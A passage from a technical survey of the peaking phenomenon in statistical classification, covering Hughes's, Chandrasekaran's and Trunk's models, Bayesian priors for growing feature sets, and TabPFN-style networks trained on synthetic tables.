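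| Estimates based on | One example per class, 2 features | One example per class, 3 features | Two examples per class, 2 features | Two examples per class, 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative frequencies | 33.3% | 37.0% | 26.0% | 26.5% |
| A uniform prior for each class separately | 27.8% | 23.1% | 23.3% | 18.7% |
| The true prior | 27.8% | 23.1% | 23.3% | 18.6% |

Relative frequencies produce peaking in a family where the optimal rule shows none. They assign probability zero to any value missing from the sample, and because the rule multiplies the features' probabilities, a single zero cancels the contribution of every other feature. The uniform prior is wrong for this family because it ignores the link between the classes, but it barely raises the error, so a designer need not know the prior exactly. Duin warned, though, that the estimates can use only the prior the designer assumes,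 while the error depends on the actual distribution of problems, and that peaking can occur again when the two differ.

He could name few cases in which a designer would really know the prior. His example is a heart defect that produces both normal and abnormal electrocardiograms in the same patient. The shapes vary from patient to patient, so each patient is a separate classification problem, and earlier patients supply the prior for the next one. A few labelled heartbeats from the new patient suffice if patients resemble each other, but earlier patients hardly help if the shapes vary widely. 37steps gives the similar case of telling apart the speakers in a recorded discussion after a short audio sample of each. In both cases, a designer must build many classifiers of the same kind, and the mean error is the right quantity to minimise. A designer with one table of data and no record of similar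 problems has to take the prior from somewhere else or do without.

### Two verdicts on Hughes

Duin became more critical of Hughes's result over time. In his thesis he took it as correct for a peculiar kind of measurement space, but later, on 37steps, he judged the model "not applicable" to the peaking that practitioners observe. He also found Van Campenhout's subtitle, *The Resolution of an Apparent Paradox*, confusing. Van Campenhout had removed Hughes's explanation of peaking, but the fact that real classifiers got worse with more features still needed an explanation.

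Three decades after the objection, Braga-Neto called Hughes's work "pioneering" and the qualitative behaviour of his curves "entirely correct". His reason was that accuracy also peaks for most individual distributions and for most classification rules, both discrete and continuous.

Van Campenhout and Braga-Neto disagree less than they seem to. Van Campenhout is right that Hughes's averaged curve does not show the effect of adding features, because within any one of Hughes's families the best rule improves with finer cells. Braga-Neto's claim is about single problems, and his evidence comes mainly from simulations by Hua and colleagues, not from Hughes's average. Hua and colleagues also found cases in which the error only fell.

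His own illustration is weaker. It is the power-law problem described earlier, in which the error rises after 16 cells. With 16 cells, the most common cell of the first class has probability 0.631, but no two cells in the 32-cell version have probabilities that add up to 0.631. The 32-cell problem therefore cannot be made by splitting each of the 16 cells in two, so Van Campenhout's objection applies to it too.

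Duin's thesis has better evidence. In his example of empty cells, the classes never overlap, and doubling the number of cells splits each one into two equal parts, as adding a coin-flip feature would. The measurement becomes finer and the problem stays the same, yet the expected error rises towards one half. So the mechanism that Hughes's critics and defenders both recognise, too many cells for too few examples, is real, and it harms a classifier when the new features carry little information and the training procedure does not account for this.

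The practical advice holds up less well than the mechanism, as the reduction from ten billion cells to about 23 shows. If the ten billion cells came from Hughes's family and the designer merged them into 23 equal groups chosen in advance, each group would pool more than 400 million random cells, and the mean accuracy would be about 50.001% even with all probabilities known. The 73.9% in his table applies to problems that have only 23 cells to begin with. Merging helps when the designer knows which values belong together, and Hughes's prior gives no basis for grouping them. Chandrasekaran (1971), in *Independence of Measurements and the Mean Recognition Accuracy*, had already urged care with Hughes's results for a related reason. The model ignores structure such as continuity between neighbouring values, which puts it at the pessimistic end of a range of possibilities.

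### Priors that stay sensible as features are added

The same question arises in regression. A regression model predicts from a weighted sum of the features, and logistic regression turns that sum into a class probability. A common prior in Bayesian analysis gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *To select or not to select* that if the features have variance 1, the weighted sum of $d$ of them has prior variance $d$. Before any data are seen, this prior implies that thirty features explain nearly all the variation in the outcome. In logistic regression, it implies that almost every object has a class probability close to 0 or 1. The modeller did not deliberately choose these assumptions, and they become more extreme with each added feature.

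As a remedy, they propose what they call a predictively consistent prior, under which the prior variance of the weighted sum stays below a fixed bound for every number of features and converges to a finite limit. One way to build such a prior is to put a prior on $R^2$, the share of the variation that all the features explain together, and then divide that share among the features at random, so that each feature's share shrinks as more are added.

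This condition is looser than the one in Duin's argument. A family of problems that stays the same as features are added will satisfy it, because features cannot explain more variation than there is. But a prior can satisfy it without describing the same family at every number of features, so the condition does not guarantee that the error never rises. Whether it works has to be tested by experiment.

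Riha and colleagues simulated 100 training examples with 30 features, all relevant and correlated with one another at 0.5. They added the features one at a time and scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to new outcomes. Predictions became worse as the model approached the true set of 30 features with independent normal priors, but not with the prior on $R^2$. Results for logistic regression were much the same, and the models with all 30 features did best whenever the features carried any information. The choice of prior mattered less when the true $R^2$ was high, and in the linear case the two priors performed similarly for 30 uncorrelated, informative features.

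In a harder test, only 15 of 50 features had any influence, and a search procedure used the training data to choose the order in which to add them. With 100 or 200 examples and independent normal priors, performance dropped as the model grew and stayed clearly lower. With the prior on $R^2$, the model could use all 50 features, including the 35 with no influence, without losing accuracy. A special selection method reached excellent performance with fewer features, which is useful when measurements cost money.

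In the simplest experiment, a single feature had a true but very weak effect. With 100 examples, a model without the feature predicted slightly better than the correct model, which included it, because the error in estimating the feature's weight outweighed the benefit of using it. A good prior makes such losses small but cannot eliminate them on every problem.

The other result comes from a simulated medical trial with 150 patients, in which the modeller estimates a treatment's effect while adjusting for 100 background features. When the signal was weak and the treatment shared the prior on $R^2$ with the background features, intervals meant to contain the true effect 90% of the time contained it 12% of the time. Each added feature reduced the share of variation that the prior allowed the treatment, much as Hughes's prior makes an old feature less useful when there are more cells. Giving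 the treatment its own prior brought the rate back to 90%.

Riha and colleagues conclude that if dropping features improves predictions, the modeller should suspect the prior first. Their experiments covered additive models with at least as many examples as features, so they did not test the case that troubles builders of classifiers most, where features far outnumber examples.

### Networks trained on synthetic problems

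For most priors nobody can compute the optimal rule exactly. Written out, the probability it gives to class $y$ for a new object is

$$P(y\mid x,S)=\int P(y\mid x,\phi)\,P(\phi\mid S)\,d\phi,$$

where $\phi$ runs over all problems in the prior. The rule averages the predictions of every possible problem and weights each problem by its probability given the training set. A recent line of work trains a neural network to approximate this average. Such a network goes by the name of prior-data fitted network, and the best-known family is TabPFN, which works on tables with one row per object and one column per feature.

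To train the network, a program draws a random problem from the prior, typically a random web of causes and effects between variables, and generates a small table from it. The network receives the labelled rows and one row whose class is hidden, and gives a probability for each class. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class. Training repeats this over a vast number of tables. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* that only the optimal rule for the prior reaches the lowest possible average penalty. The network therefore moves towards that rule without anyone calculating it. A user can later give the network the whole training set from a real table, along with the new objects, and it classifies them without further fitting.

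To see how close such a network comes, Hülskamp and colleagues chose a prior simple enough for a slow but accurate sampling method to approximate the optimal rule, and compared the two. The sampling method still did better, but the gap was small. It was widest for training sets of a size that had been rare in the network's own training. They also split a network's error on real data into three parts:

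- the price that even the optimal rule pays for having a finite sample;
- the network's distance from the optimal rule;
- the mismatch between the prior and the real problems.

Training the network longer or better can reduce only the second of these. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes the same dependence in a set of networks trained only on synthetic tables, which work well on a real table to the extent that it resembles tables from the prior. Duin's difficulty now falls to the people who write the program that generates the problems, rather than to the designer. His guarantee against peaking holds only to the extent that the network approximates the optimal rule, and only if the generated narrow tables look like wide ones with columns removed.

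Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested how TabPFN handles random features. They generated 1,500 training rows with two informative features and raised the total number of features from 4 to 512 by adding random ones. They measured performance by the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. This was 0.974 with eight features and remained high and stable up to 512. The two informative features kept receiving the most attention, which governs how strongly one part of the input influences another. The network had learned to give the added features almost no weight, as Duin's optimal rule may do with a new feature. The test was mild, however, because even the widest table had about three rows per feature, and two strong features among independent noise are not hard to find with 1,500 examples.

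TabPFN's second version could not handle more than about 500 features well. In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) attributed this to training on too few wide tables, not to a lack of network capacity. They trained the network further on synthetic tables with 40 to 400 rows. They widened each table from an initial 50 to 350 features to as many as 8,000 by mixing a few of the original columns at a time and adding noise, to imitate genetic data. The resulting network matched or exceeded the original, coped better with noise, and worked on tables with more than 30,000 features. The architecture stayed the same apart from a few switched-off preprocessing steps, so the gain came mainly from a prior that included tables like those the network would be used on.

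*TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report, provides the newest evidence on real data. Its benchmark includes six classification tasks with 102 to 322 examples and 1,117 to 22,215 features. TabPFN networks performed well on these tasks, though Hughes's curve would predict accuracy little better than guessing with so few examples and so many features. Combining more copies of the network to cover more of the features improved the results substantially, while methods based on decision trees tended to fit noise. But the benchmark compares methods on tables with a fixed number of features, so it does not show whether the same network would have done better with a few hundred well-chosen ones.

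## When independent features always help

When the prior is known, the best rule never loses mean accuracy as features are added. This result does not specify how much accuracy the new features add, and it does not apply when the designer does not know the prior. Both problems are easier to study when the features are independent within each class, and in the early 1970s researchers hoped that peaking would disappear in that case.

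Two features are independent within a class if, among members of that class, knowing one feature is no help in predicting the other. They can still be related in the mixed pile. A pitted fruit is more likely to have segments, but only because both features point to an orange. With such features, the probability of a whole combination $x$ in class $A$ is a product:

$$P(x\mid A)=\prod_{i}P(x_i\mid A).$$

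Naive Bayes is the rule that compares these products, each weighted by how common its class is. Kuncheva and colleagues illustrate it with two equally common diseases and three signs. The signs have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 under the first disease and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 under the second. An animal with the first and third signs but not the second scores 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.072 for the first disease and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.014 for the second, so the rule chooses the first disease.

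### One example of one class

Before 1971 nobody knew whether peaking occurs with independent features. Chandrasekaran studied yes-or-no features and two equally common classes. Feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ in the first class and $q_i$ in the second, and all these probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If $s$ of the $m$ examples of a class have a feature, the rule estimates its probability in that class as $(s+1)/(m+2)$. This Bayes estimate is the corrected estimate from the discussion of Hughes's model, applied to two cells.

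Evaluating his exact formula for the mean accuracy with ten features and twenty examples per class would have taken days of computing, so he worked out an extreme case with one example of the first class and none of the second.

This case can be followed by hand. Compare a new object with the single example, feature by feature. If the object belongs to the first class, the two agree on a feature with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which averages 2/3 over the prior. If it belongs to the second class, they agree with probability 1/2. With $d$ features, a particular pattern of $j$ agreements therefore has probability $2^j/3^d$ in the first class and $1/2^d$ in the second. The rule chooses the class with the larger value, and there are $\binom{d}{j}$ such patterns, so

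$$\text{mean accuracy}=\frac12\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{d}{j}\max\left\{\frac{2^j}{3^d},\,\frac{1}{2^d}\right\}.$$

One feature gives an accuracy of ½(1/2 + 2/3) = 0.583, and two give ½(1/4 + 2/4 + 4/9) = 0.597. For any number of features, the rule assigns the object to the first class when it agrees with the example on more than 58.5% of them. With 100 features, members of the first class agree on about 67 and members of the second on about 50, and both counts typically vary by about five. The gap between the two averages grows in proportion to $d$ and the variation only in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so the accuracy approaches 100% as features are added.

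The table sets this case beside Hughes's model, which has $2^d$ cells, and beside two others that follow from Chandrasekaran's assumptions.

| Features $d$ | Hughes's model, one example per class | Independent, one example of one class | Independent, one example per class | Independent, known probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.741 |
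| 10 | 0.500 | 0.705 | 0.774 | 0.935 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.957 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

With one example per class, features on which the two examples agree do not affect the decision. On each remaining feature, the new object matches its own class's example with probability 2/3, and the rule takes a majority vote over these features. When the probabilities are known, Chandrasekaran's formula equals the chance that a majority of $2d-1$ independent votes are correct, when each is correct with probability 2/3.

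Dropping a feature from this family leaves the same family with one feature fewer, so the known-prior argument already implies that mean accuracy never falls as features are added. Chandrasekaran also showed that mean accuracy approaches 100%, a limit that depends heavily on the prior. Two probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so each new feature is, on average, quite informative, however many there are.

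Chandrasekaran acknowledged that other priors would presumably give a limit below 100%, and that real patterns don't offer unlimited numbers of independent measurements. He meant the result as a qualitative lesson, not as a basis for design. He also conjectured that a feature independent of all the earlier ones never lowers the mean accuracy, even if those earlier features depend on one another. The known-prior argument confirms this for a designer who knows the prior, because it allows any kind of dependence.

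### What an estimated zero does

How a classifier estimates probabilities can matter more than whether its features are independent. In Duin's example from the previous section, a feature with probability $p$ in one class has probability $1-p$ in the other. With one example of each class, adding a third feature raised the mean error with relative frequencies but lowered it with Bayes estimates. Relative frequencies are the maximum-likelihood estimates here, the values that make the observed sample most probable.

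The relative frequency from a single example is always 0 or 1, so one disagreement rules a class out. The rule classifies an object only if it matches one class's example on every feature, and otherwise guesses. On each feature, an object agrees with its own class's example with probability 2/3 on average and with the other class's example with probability 1/3. The mean error is therefore

$$\frac12-\frac12\left[\left(\tfrac23\right)^d-\left(\tfrac13\right)^d\right].$$

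This gives 33.3% for one feature and for two, 37.0% for three and 49.1% for ten. More features make a perfect match rarer.

The Bayes estimates from one example are 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1 and 0. A disagreement then halves a class's relative score instead of reducing it to zero, so the rule chooses the class whose example agrees with the object on more features. With ten features, its mean error is 8.7%, while the other rule is close to guessing when given the same two examples.

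More training examples delay the rise in error but do not prevent it. Suppose there are ten examples of each class and 100 features, and each feature is present in 30% of a class. About 57% of that class's members then have at least one feature that none of its ten examples had, so multiplying relative frequencies gives their true class a probability of zero. Duin proved that, for any fixed number of examples, if features that vary within both classes are added indefinitely, the product becomes zero for both classes for almost every object, and the error returns to that of guessing. Chandrasekaran and Jain (1975), in *Independence, Measurement Complexity, and Classification Performance*, found that a larger training set raises the peak in accuracy and moves it to a larger number of features, but never removes it.

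### Informative features that mislead

Chandrasekaran's theorem applies to the average over all problems in the family. Chandrasekaran and Jain found that on a single problem, a rule that uses the same Bayes estimates can still fall to 50% accuracy as independent, informative features are added.

With one example per class, the rule uses only the features on which the two examples differ. The probability that only the first class's example has a given feature is $p(1-q)$, and the probability that only the second's has it is $q(1-p)$, a difference of $p-q$. A member of the first class has the feature with probability $p$, so the feature gives it an average net vote of $(p-q)(2p-1)$ for its own class. For a member of the second class, the average net vote for its own class is $(q-p)(2q-1)$. With many features, the rule gets both classes right only if both of these net votes, summed over the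 features, keep growing.

If every feature is present in 90% of the first class and 60% of the second, each feature adds an average of 0.24 of a vote for the correct class when the object belongs to the first class, but subtracts 0.06 when it belongs to the second. The second class loses votes because the rule, based on the examples, usually treats a feature as a sign of the first class, and most members of the second class have it too. Expected accuracy rises from 54.5% with one feature to about 65% with around twenty, then falls to 59% with a hundred and 50% with a thousand, when the rule assigns nearly every object to the first class. A classifier that used the true probabilities would be right about 95% of the time with twenty features.

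A feature helps both classes, on average, if $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of one half. Chandrasekaran and Jain showed that more examples make the harmful range of $p$ and $q$ smaller. If $p$ and $q$ are 90% and 60%, two examples per class are too few for the error to tend to zero as features are added. Three are enough, but the error falls extremely slowly.

This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the prior makes a feature with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 as likely as one with 0.6 and 0.9. If half of the features were reversed, members of either class would gain an average of (0.24 − 0.06)/2 = 0.09 of a vote per feature, and the error would tend to zero. The two net votes always add up to $2(p-q)^2$, which cannot be negative.

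*The mean recognition performance for independent distributions* (Duin, 1978) gives conditions under which mean accuracy tends to 100% as features are added, for a class of independent features. Duin's thesis sets out a proof. The features can be continuous, as long as they are all of one type and their parameters are drawn independently from one distribution. That distribution must stay the same if the two classes swap parameters. The estimates must also favour the right class on average, whatever the true parameters. Duin considered the swapping condition the most demanding, and the 90% and 60% problem violates it.

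A designer with a thousand features could notice that most of them are common in both classes and adjust the estimates accordingly. Duin suggested that James–Stein estimators, which adjust each of many similar estimates using the others, might avoid peaking with independent features, but he had not investigated whether they would.

### When extra examples hurt

In Chandrasekaran and Jain's other example, the features are continuous. Each is normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, and only its mean differs between them. The designer estimates the means by the sample averages, and the rule assigns a new object to the class whose estimated means are nearer.

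Suppose there are 10 examples of the first class and 100 of the second, and the true means differ by 0.2 on every feature. For a member of the first class, the expected squared distance to its own class's estimated mean is 1 + 1/10 = 1.1 per feature. The expected squared distance to the other class's estimated mean is 1 + 0.2² + 1/100 = 1.05. The wrong mean is nearer on average because it is estimated more accurately, from a larger sample. As features are added, the rule assigns almost every object to the second class, and the error tends to 50%.

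The designer can fix this by discarding 90 examples of the second class. The distance to the wrong mean then becomes 1 + 0.04 + 0.1 = 1.14, and the error tends to zero. Chandrasekaran and Jain called this "certainly counter-intuitive" and reported a simulation with unequal sample sizes in which accuracy rose and then fell as features were added.

A Bayes rule with a suitable prior is a better remedy than discarding data because it accounts for the uncertainty of each estimated mean. Its accuracy, averaged over the prior, keeps improving with more features. The plug-in rule treats means estimated from ten examples and from a hundred as equally reliable. Chandrasekaran and Jain thought suitable weights could correct this without a prior.

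### The mean and the spread of the evidence

All of these cases depend on one quantity, the estimated log-likelihood ratio. For equally common classes it is

$$R(x)=\sum_{i}\bigl[\ln \hat P(x_i\mid A)-\ln \hat P(x_i\mid B)\bigr],$$

where the hats mark estimates. The rule names class $A$ when $R$ is positive and class $B$ when it is negative. $R$ varies from object to object and from one training set to another.

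In 1975 Chandrasekaran and Jain proposed a test for whether designers can add independent features without limit. They claimed that accuracy tends to 100% if and only if the mean of $R$ grows without bound in the right direction for both classes. Their proof used the central limit theorem to treat $R$ as approximately normal when there are many features.

J. W. Van Ness showed in 1977 that the test was neither necessary nor sufficient. The central limit theorem does not hold for every series of features, and the standard deviation of $R$ can grow as fast as its mean. A mean of 1,000 is weak evidence if the standard deviation is also 1,000. Duin pointed out in the same year that accuracy can fall temporarily on its way to 100%.

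Chandrasekaran and Jain accepted the corrections and published a new condition. For members of $A$, the mean of $R$ divided by its standard deviation must tend to infinity, and for members of $B$ to minus infinity. This is sufficient because of Chebyshev's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution. If $R$ has mean $\mu>0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for members of $A$, then

$$\Pr(R<0\mid A)\le \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}.$$

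If the mean is three times the standard deviation, the rule misclassifies at most one member of $A$ in nine, and if it is ten times the standard deviation, at most one in a hundred. Van Ness showed that the condition is also sufficient when the features depend on one another, but this does not change the conclusions of the two examples above. When the features are independent and identically distributed, the mean of $R$ grows in proportion to $d$ and the standard deviation in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so their ratio grows like $\sqrt d$. In both examples, however, the ratio grows in the wrong direction for one class.

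Duin added that the error tends to one half if the ratio tends to zero for both classes and the distribution of $R$ becomes symmetric, like a normal distribution. $R$ then becomes as likely to be positive as negative. This happens when a designer starts with a few good features and keeps adding independent, worthless ones. On average these add nothing to the mean, but their estimation errors keep increasing the standard deviation.

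From these conditions Duin drew three causes of peaking in the expected error, which he described as closely related:

1. bad estimators;
2. a variance of $R$ that grows quickly;
3. a mean of $R$ that grows slowly.

Relative frequencies are a bad estimator here because an estimated zero makes the logarithm infinite, so $R$ has no finite variance. The variance can also grow because of the problem itself. Duin cites a result by Van Ness for normally distributed classes with known variances and unknown means, in which peaking occurs if the variance of each new feature increases fast enough. A designer can replace a bad estimator, but has less control over how slowly the mean of $R$ grows. The mean can grow slowly even when every feature is informative, if each new one carries less information than the last.

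## Trunk's example: every feature informative, yet the error climbs to one half

Peaking can occur just because the distance between the class means grows slowly as features are added, even when every feature separates the classes and the designer uses a sound estimator. *A Problem of Dimensionality* (Trunk, 1979) demonstrates this in two pages. As the number of features grows, the error in Trunk's problem tends to zero if the designer knows the class means, but to one half if the designer estimates them from a fixed number of examples. Authors have since cited the example to explain peaking, and researchers still use it as test data. *Statistically valid explainable black-box machine learning*, a paper on brain imaging, uses it to check a method for finding important features.

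### The problem with known means

Trunk's two classes are equally common. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Feature $i$ has mean $1/\sqrt i$ in the first class and $-1/\sqrt i$ in the second, so the means are ±1 for the first feature, ±0.5 for the fourth and ±0.1 for the hundredth.

Let $\Phi(-t)$ be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $-t$. A classifier that uses only feature $i$ has error $\Phi(-1/\sqrt i)$, which is 15.9% for the first feature, 24.0% for the second, 46.0% for the hundredth and 49.6% for the ten-thousandth. The error is below 50% for every feature, but only slightly below it for the late ones.

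Write $\mu_i$ for $1/\sqrt i$. The best rule for $d$ features computes the score

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mu_i x_i$$

and chooses the first class if $z$ is positive. This score is half the log-likelihood ratio $R$ of the previous section. For an object of the first class, the term $\mu_i x_i$ has mean $1/i$ and variance $1/i$. The whole score therefore has mean and variance both equal to

$$H=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1d.$$

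The rule errs when the score falls more than $\sqrt H$ standard deviations below its mean, so the error is $\Phi(-\sqrt H)$. The sum $H$ grows without limit, so the error tends to zero. But $H$ grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $d$, and reaching an error of 0.1% takes about 10,000 features.

### Estimating the means from $m$ examples

Chang (2005), in the Columbia University lecture *EE 6885 Statistical Pattern Recognition*, sets out the steps of Trunk's calculation. The means of the second class are those of the first with the sign reversed, so there is only one list of means to estimate. The designer reverses the sign of every example from the second class, then averages all $m$ examples from the two classes together. The estimate $\hat\mu_i$ then has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $1/m$.

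The plug-in rule uses the estimates as weights, so its score is $\sum\hat\mu_i x_i$. For a new object of the first class, $\hat\mu_i$ and $x_i$ are independent, so their product has mean $\mu_i^2$ and variance

$$(\mu_i^2+1)\left(\mu_i^2+\tfrac1m\right)-\mu_i^4=\left(1+\tfrac1m\right)\mu_i^2+\tfrac1m.$$

Adding up over $d$ features gives the score a mean of $H$ and a variance of $(1+\frac1m)H+\frac dm$. If the score is roughly normal, the expected error is

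$$\bar\varepsilon\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{H}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac1m\right)H+\frac dm}}\right).$$

*Statistical Pattern Recognition*, a widely read 2000 review by Jain, Duin and Mao, reproduces this formula. The formula is approximate because a sum of products of normal variables is not exactly normal. With one feature and 25 examples, it gives an error of 16.8%, but the exact value is 15.9%. From ten features on, it overstates the error by less than half a percentage point.

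The term $(1+\frac1m)H$ is almost the same as the variance with known means. The error rises because of the term $d/m$, to which each feature adds $1/m$, however little it adds to $H$. The mean of the score grows like $\log d$ and its standard deviation like $\sqrt d$, so their ratio tends to zero, which is Duin's condition for an error of one half.

| Features $d$ | $H$ | Error with known means | Error with 25 examples | Error with 100 examples |
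|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| 47 | 4.44 | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 5.19 | 1.1% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 0.3% | 13.9% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 0.1% | 31.4% | 17.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | under 0.01% | 47.1% | 44.3% |

With 25 examples, the error is lowest at about 47 features, and doubling that number raises it by less than half a percentage point. With 100 examples, the lowest error is 1.8%, at about 156 features, but the error still rises as more are added.

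Geometrically, the weights define a direction in feature space, and the rule classifies an object by its position along that direction. The true list of means has squared length $H$, and the estimation errors have a squared length of about $d/m$. With 25 examples and 47 features, these squared lengths are 4.4 and 1.9, and the estimated direction is about 33 degrees from the true one. With 10,000 features they are 9.8 and 400, and the angle is about 81 degrees. At 90 degrees the rule would do no better than guessing. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved that in high dimensions almost every randomly chosen direction does about as badly as guessing, even when the classes are well separated. In their simulation, random directions gave an average error of 49.9%.

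### When the next feature pays

The formula also gives the condition under which one more feature lowers the error. Suppose the rule already uses $d$ features, and the next one has a squared mean of $a$. Adding it raises the mean of the score from $H$ to $H+a$ and the variance by $(1+\frac1m)a+\frac1m$. The error falls if the squared mean of the score grows by a larger factor than the variance. For small $a$, this works out as

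$$\frac1a<(m+1)+\frac{2}{\bar a},$$

where $\bar a=H/d$ is the average squared mean of the features already in use.

When the sample is so small for the number of features that $d/m$ dominates the variance, $2/\bar a$ is much larger than $m+1$. The next feature then lowers the classifier's error only if its squared mean exceeds about half of $\bar a$. When examples are plentiful, $m+1$ dominates, and a feature helps if its mean exceeds about $1/\sqrt m$, the typical error in estimating that mean.

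In Trunk's problem $1/a$ is the feature's number in the list. With 25 examples and 46 features in use, the right-hand side is 26 + 20.8 = 46.8, so adding the 47th feature leaves the error roughly unchanged. Both terms matter here, and the rule of half the average would have stopped adding features far too early. At 1,000 features the rule is nearly accurate. The average squared mean is then 0.0075, and the next feature would need a squared mean of 0.0034 to reduce the error, but has only 0.001.

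With $m$ examples, the best number of features is about $(m+1)\,H/(H-2)$, which is more than the number of examples. It is about 23 for 10 examples, 47 for 25, 156 for 100 and 1,350 for 1,000. Hughes's optimum for 1,000 examples was only 23 cells, because his rule estimates every cell separately, while Trunk's estimates one number per feature.

Jain and colleagues concluded from Trunk's example that a designer with few examples should select a small number of salient features. They also repeated the common rule of thumb that a designer should have at least ten training examples per class for each feature. That rule is much too strict for Trunk's problem. With 25 examples, it allows only one feature, which gives an error of about 16%, while 47 features would give 4.1%. The rule may suit classifiers that estimate more than the mean of each feature.

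Whether the error rises at all depends on how fast the features weaken. Suppose the means fell off as $1/i^{1/4}$ instead of $1/i^{1/2}$, so that the ten-thousandth feature had means of ±0.1 instead of ±0.01. The sum of squared means would then grow like $2\sqrt d$, as fast as the standard deviation of the noise. The ratio in the formula would level off at $2\sqrt m$, which is 10 for 25 examples, and the error would be practically zero. The error tends to zero if the means fall more slowly than $1/i^{1/4}$, and to one half if they fall faster, as Trunk's do. Fan and Fan found the same balance in a more general setting, where features may be correlated and the designer estimates the means separately for each class. The deciding quantity is the total squared difference between the class means, relative to the square root of the number of features.

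### Shrinking the later features

On 37steps, Duin tested how much of the effect depends on Trunk's setup. He used 25 training objects per class and the nearest-mean classifier, which assigns an object to the class whose estimated mean is closer. This classifier estimates the two class means separately, but the formula with $m=50$ still describes it well. The formula gives a minimum error of about 3%, near 85 features, and an error of about 8% with 1,000 features. Duin also tried two classifiers that use more than the class means. Their errors also fell and then rose, and were higher than the nearest-mean classifier's throughout. One of them had a separate spike in error at 50 features.

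Anyone with Matlab can reproduce such a curve using *gentrunk*, a function in Duin's PRTools software that generates Trunk's data. The example in its documentation uses five training objects per class and up to 200 features. Here the formula, adjusted for the separate means, predicts that the error falls to a minimum of about 8% at just over 20 features and rises to about 14% at 200.

In his first variation, Duin shrank the later features so that they counted for less. The rise disappeared, and the error with all features was lower than before. A short calculation shows how much a designer could gain. Give feature $i$ an extra weight $w_i$, so that the score becomes $\sum w_i\hat\mu_i x_i$. The ratio of the score's mean to its standard deviation is largest when $w_i$ is proportional to

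$$\frac{1}{m+1+i}.$$

With 25 examples, the 28th feature gets half the weight of the first and the 1,000th about 3% of it. With these weights the error falls with every added feature and levels off at about 2.7%, below the 4.1% that the designer gets by keeping the best 47 features at full weight. Even with infinitely many features and the best possible weights, the designer does no better than one who knows the means and uses only 22 features.

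Like the good prior earlier, the weights encode the knowledge that late features are weak. Duin objects that practitioners seldom have this knowledge, and that those who do would not discard it, as the plain nearest-mean rule does. If the best weights are estimated from the training examples, estimating them is part of the training. In another post on 37steps, he writes that the weights have to be set before training and that it is unclear how to do this.

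### Random order

Designers more often receive features in no particular order. For his second variation, Duin shuffled the first 1,000 features and averaged the error over many shuffles. The error started high, because a feature drawn at random is probably weak, and fell as stronger features were added. It never rose, but it also never got as low as it does at around 85 features in the original order.

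The rule for when a feature lowers the error explains why the error does not rise when the features are shuffled. In a random order, the next feature has on average the same squared mean as those already in use, and it needs at most about half of that to lower the error. In Trunk's order, each feature is weaker than all those before it, and beyond the minimum its squared mean is less than half their average. Duin's proof for independent features does not cover Trunk's order because it assumes that the parameters of all features come from one distribution, an assumption that shuffling comes close to meeting.

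The order in which features are added affects the error only before all 1,000 are in use. The nearest-mean classifier sums one term per feature, so with the same training objects it makes the same final decisions in any order. Shrinking can change the final error because it changes the classifier itself.

A designer who adds the features in shuffled order sees the error fall all the way to about 8% and has no reason to stop, although a well-chosen subset of 85 of the same features would give about 3%. The curve shows whether adding features in that particular order raises the error, but not whether some smaller subset would do better than the full set.

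### Ranking by the training data

Duin's third variation ranks the features by how well each one separates the classes in the training data. The error fell to low values with far fewer features than in a random order, and it ended at the same value because both orders end with the full set of features. The curve fluctuated a little but did not rise systematically as it had in the original order.

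One reason is that the ranking puts the features with the smallest estimated means last, and the nearest-mean rule weights each feature by its estimated mean, so late features add little noise. If no feature carried any information, the half with the smallest estimates would contribute only about 7% of the noise. Trunk's weak features also carry a good deal of information together. Those after the fiftieth contribute 40% of the total $H$ for 1,000 features, which partly offsets the noise they add.

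Ranking features by the data does not stop the error from rising when most features carry no information. Fan and Fan simulated two classes with 4,500 features, of which only about 90 differed between the classes, many of them only weakly. They drew 30 training examples per class, ranked the features by the difference between the two sample means relative to its standard error, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The average error fell to 1.28% with a small number of features, then climbed steadily to 25.2% with all 4,500. Ranking by the true differences lowered the minimum to 0.20%, but the error with all the features was still 25.2%.

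Here the ranking puts most of the useful features near the top, followed by thousands of useless ones. Fan and Fan also tested a method that chooses the cut-off from the training data by weighing the accumulated signal against the accumulated noise, as the pay-off rule does. It kept about 30 features on average and had an error of 1.5%, close to the lowest point of the curve.

So the error in Duin's third variation doesn't rise, and the gradual decline of Trunk's features is as much a reason for this as the ranking. None of the 1,000 features in Duin's experiment was pure noise. Fan and Fan had genetic data in mind, where a designer may measure thousands of genes to find a few dozen that matter, and their simulation is more realistic for such data.

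### How realistic the example is

Duin considered Trunk's problem an extreme case, useful mainly as a warning against "a careless use of the traditional procedures". For peaking as sharp as Trunk's, the features must be added in order of usefulness, and the designer must ignore that order when training. He concluded that a sharp peak is easy to construct but the effect may be much weaker in practice.

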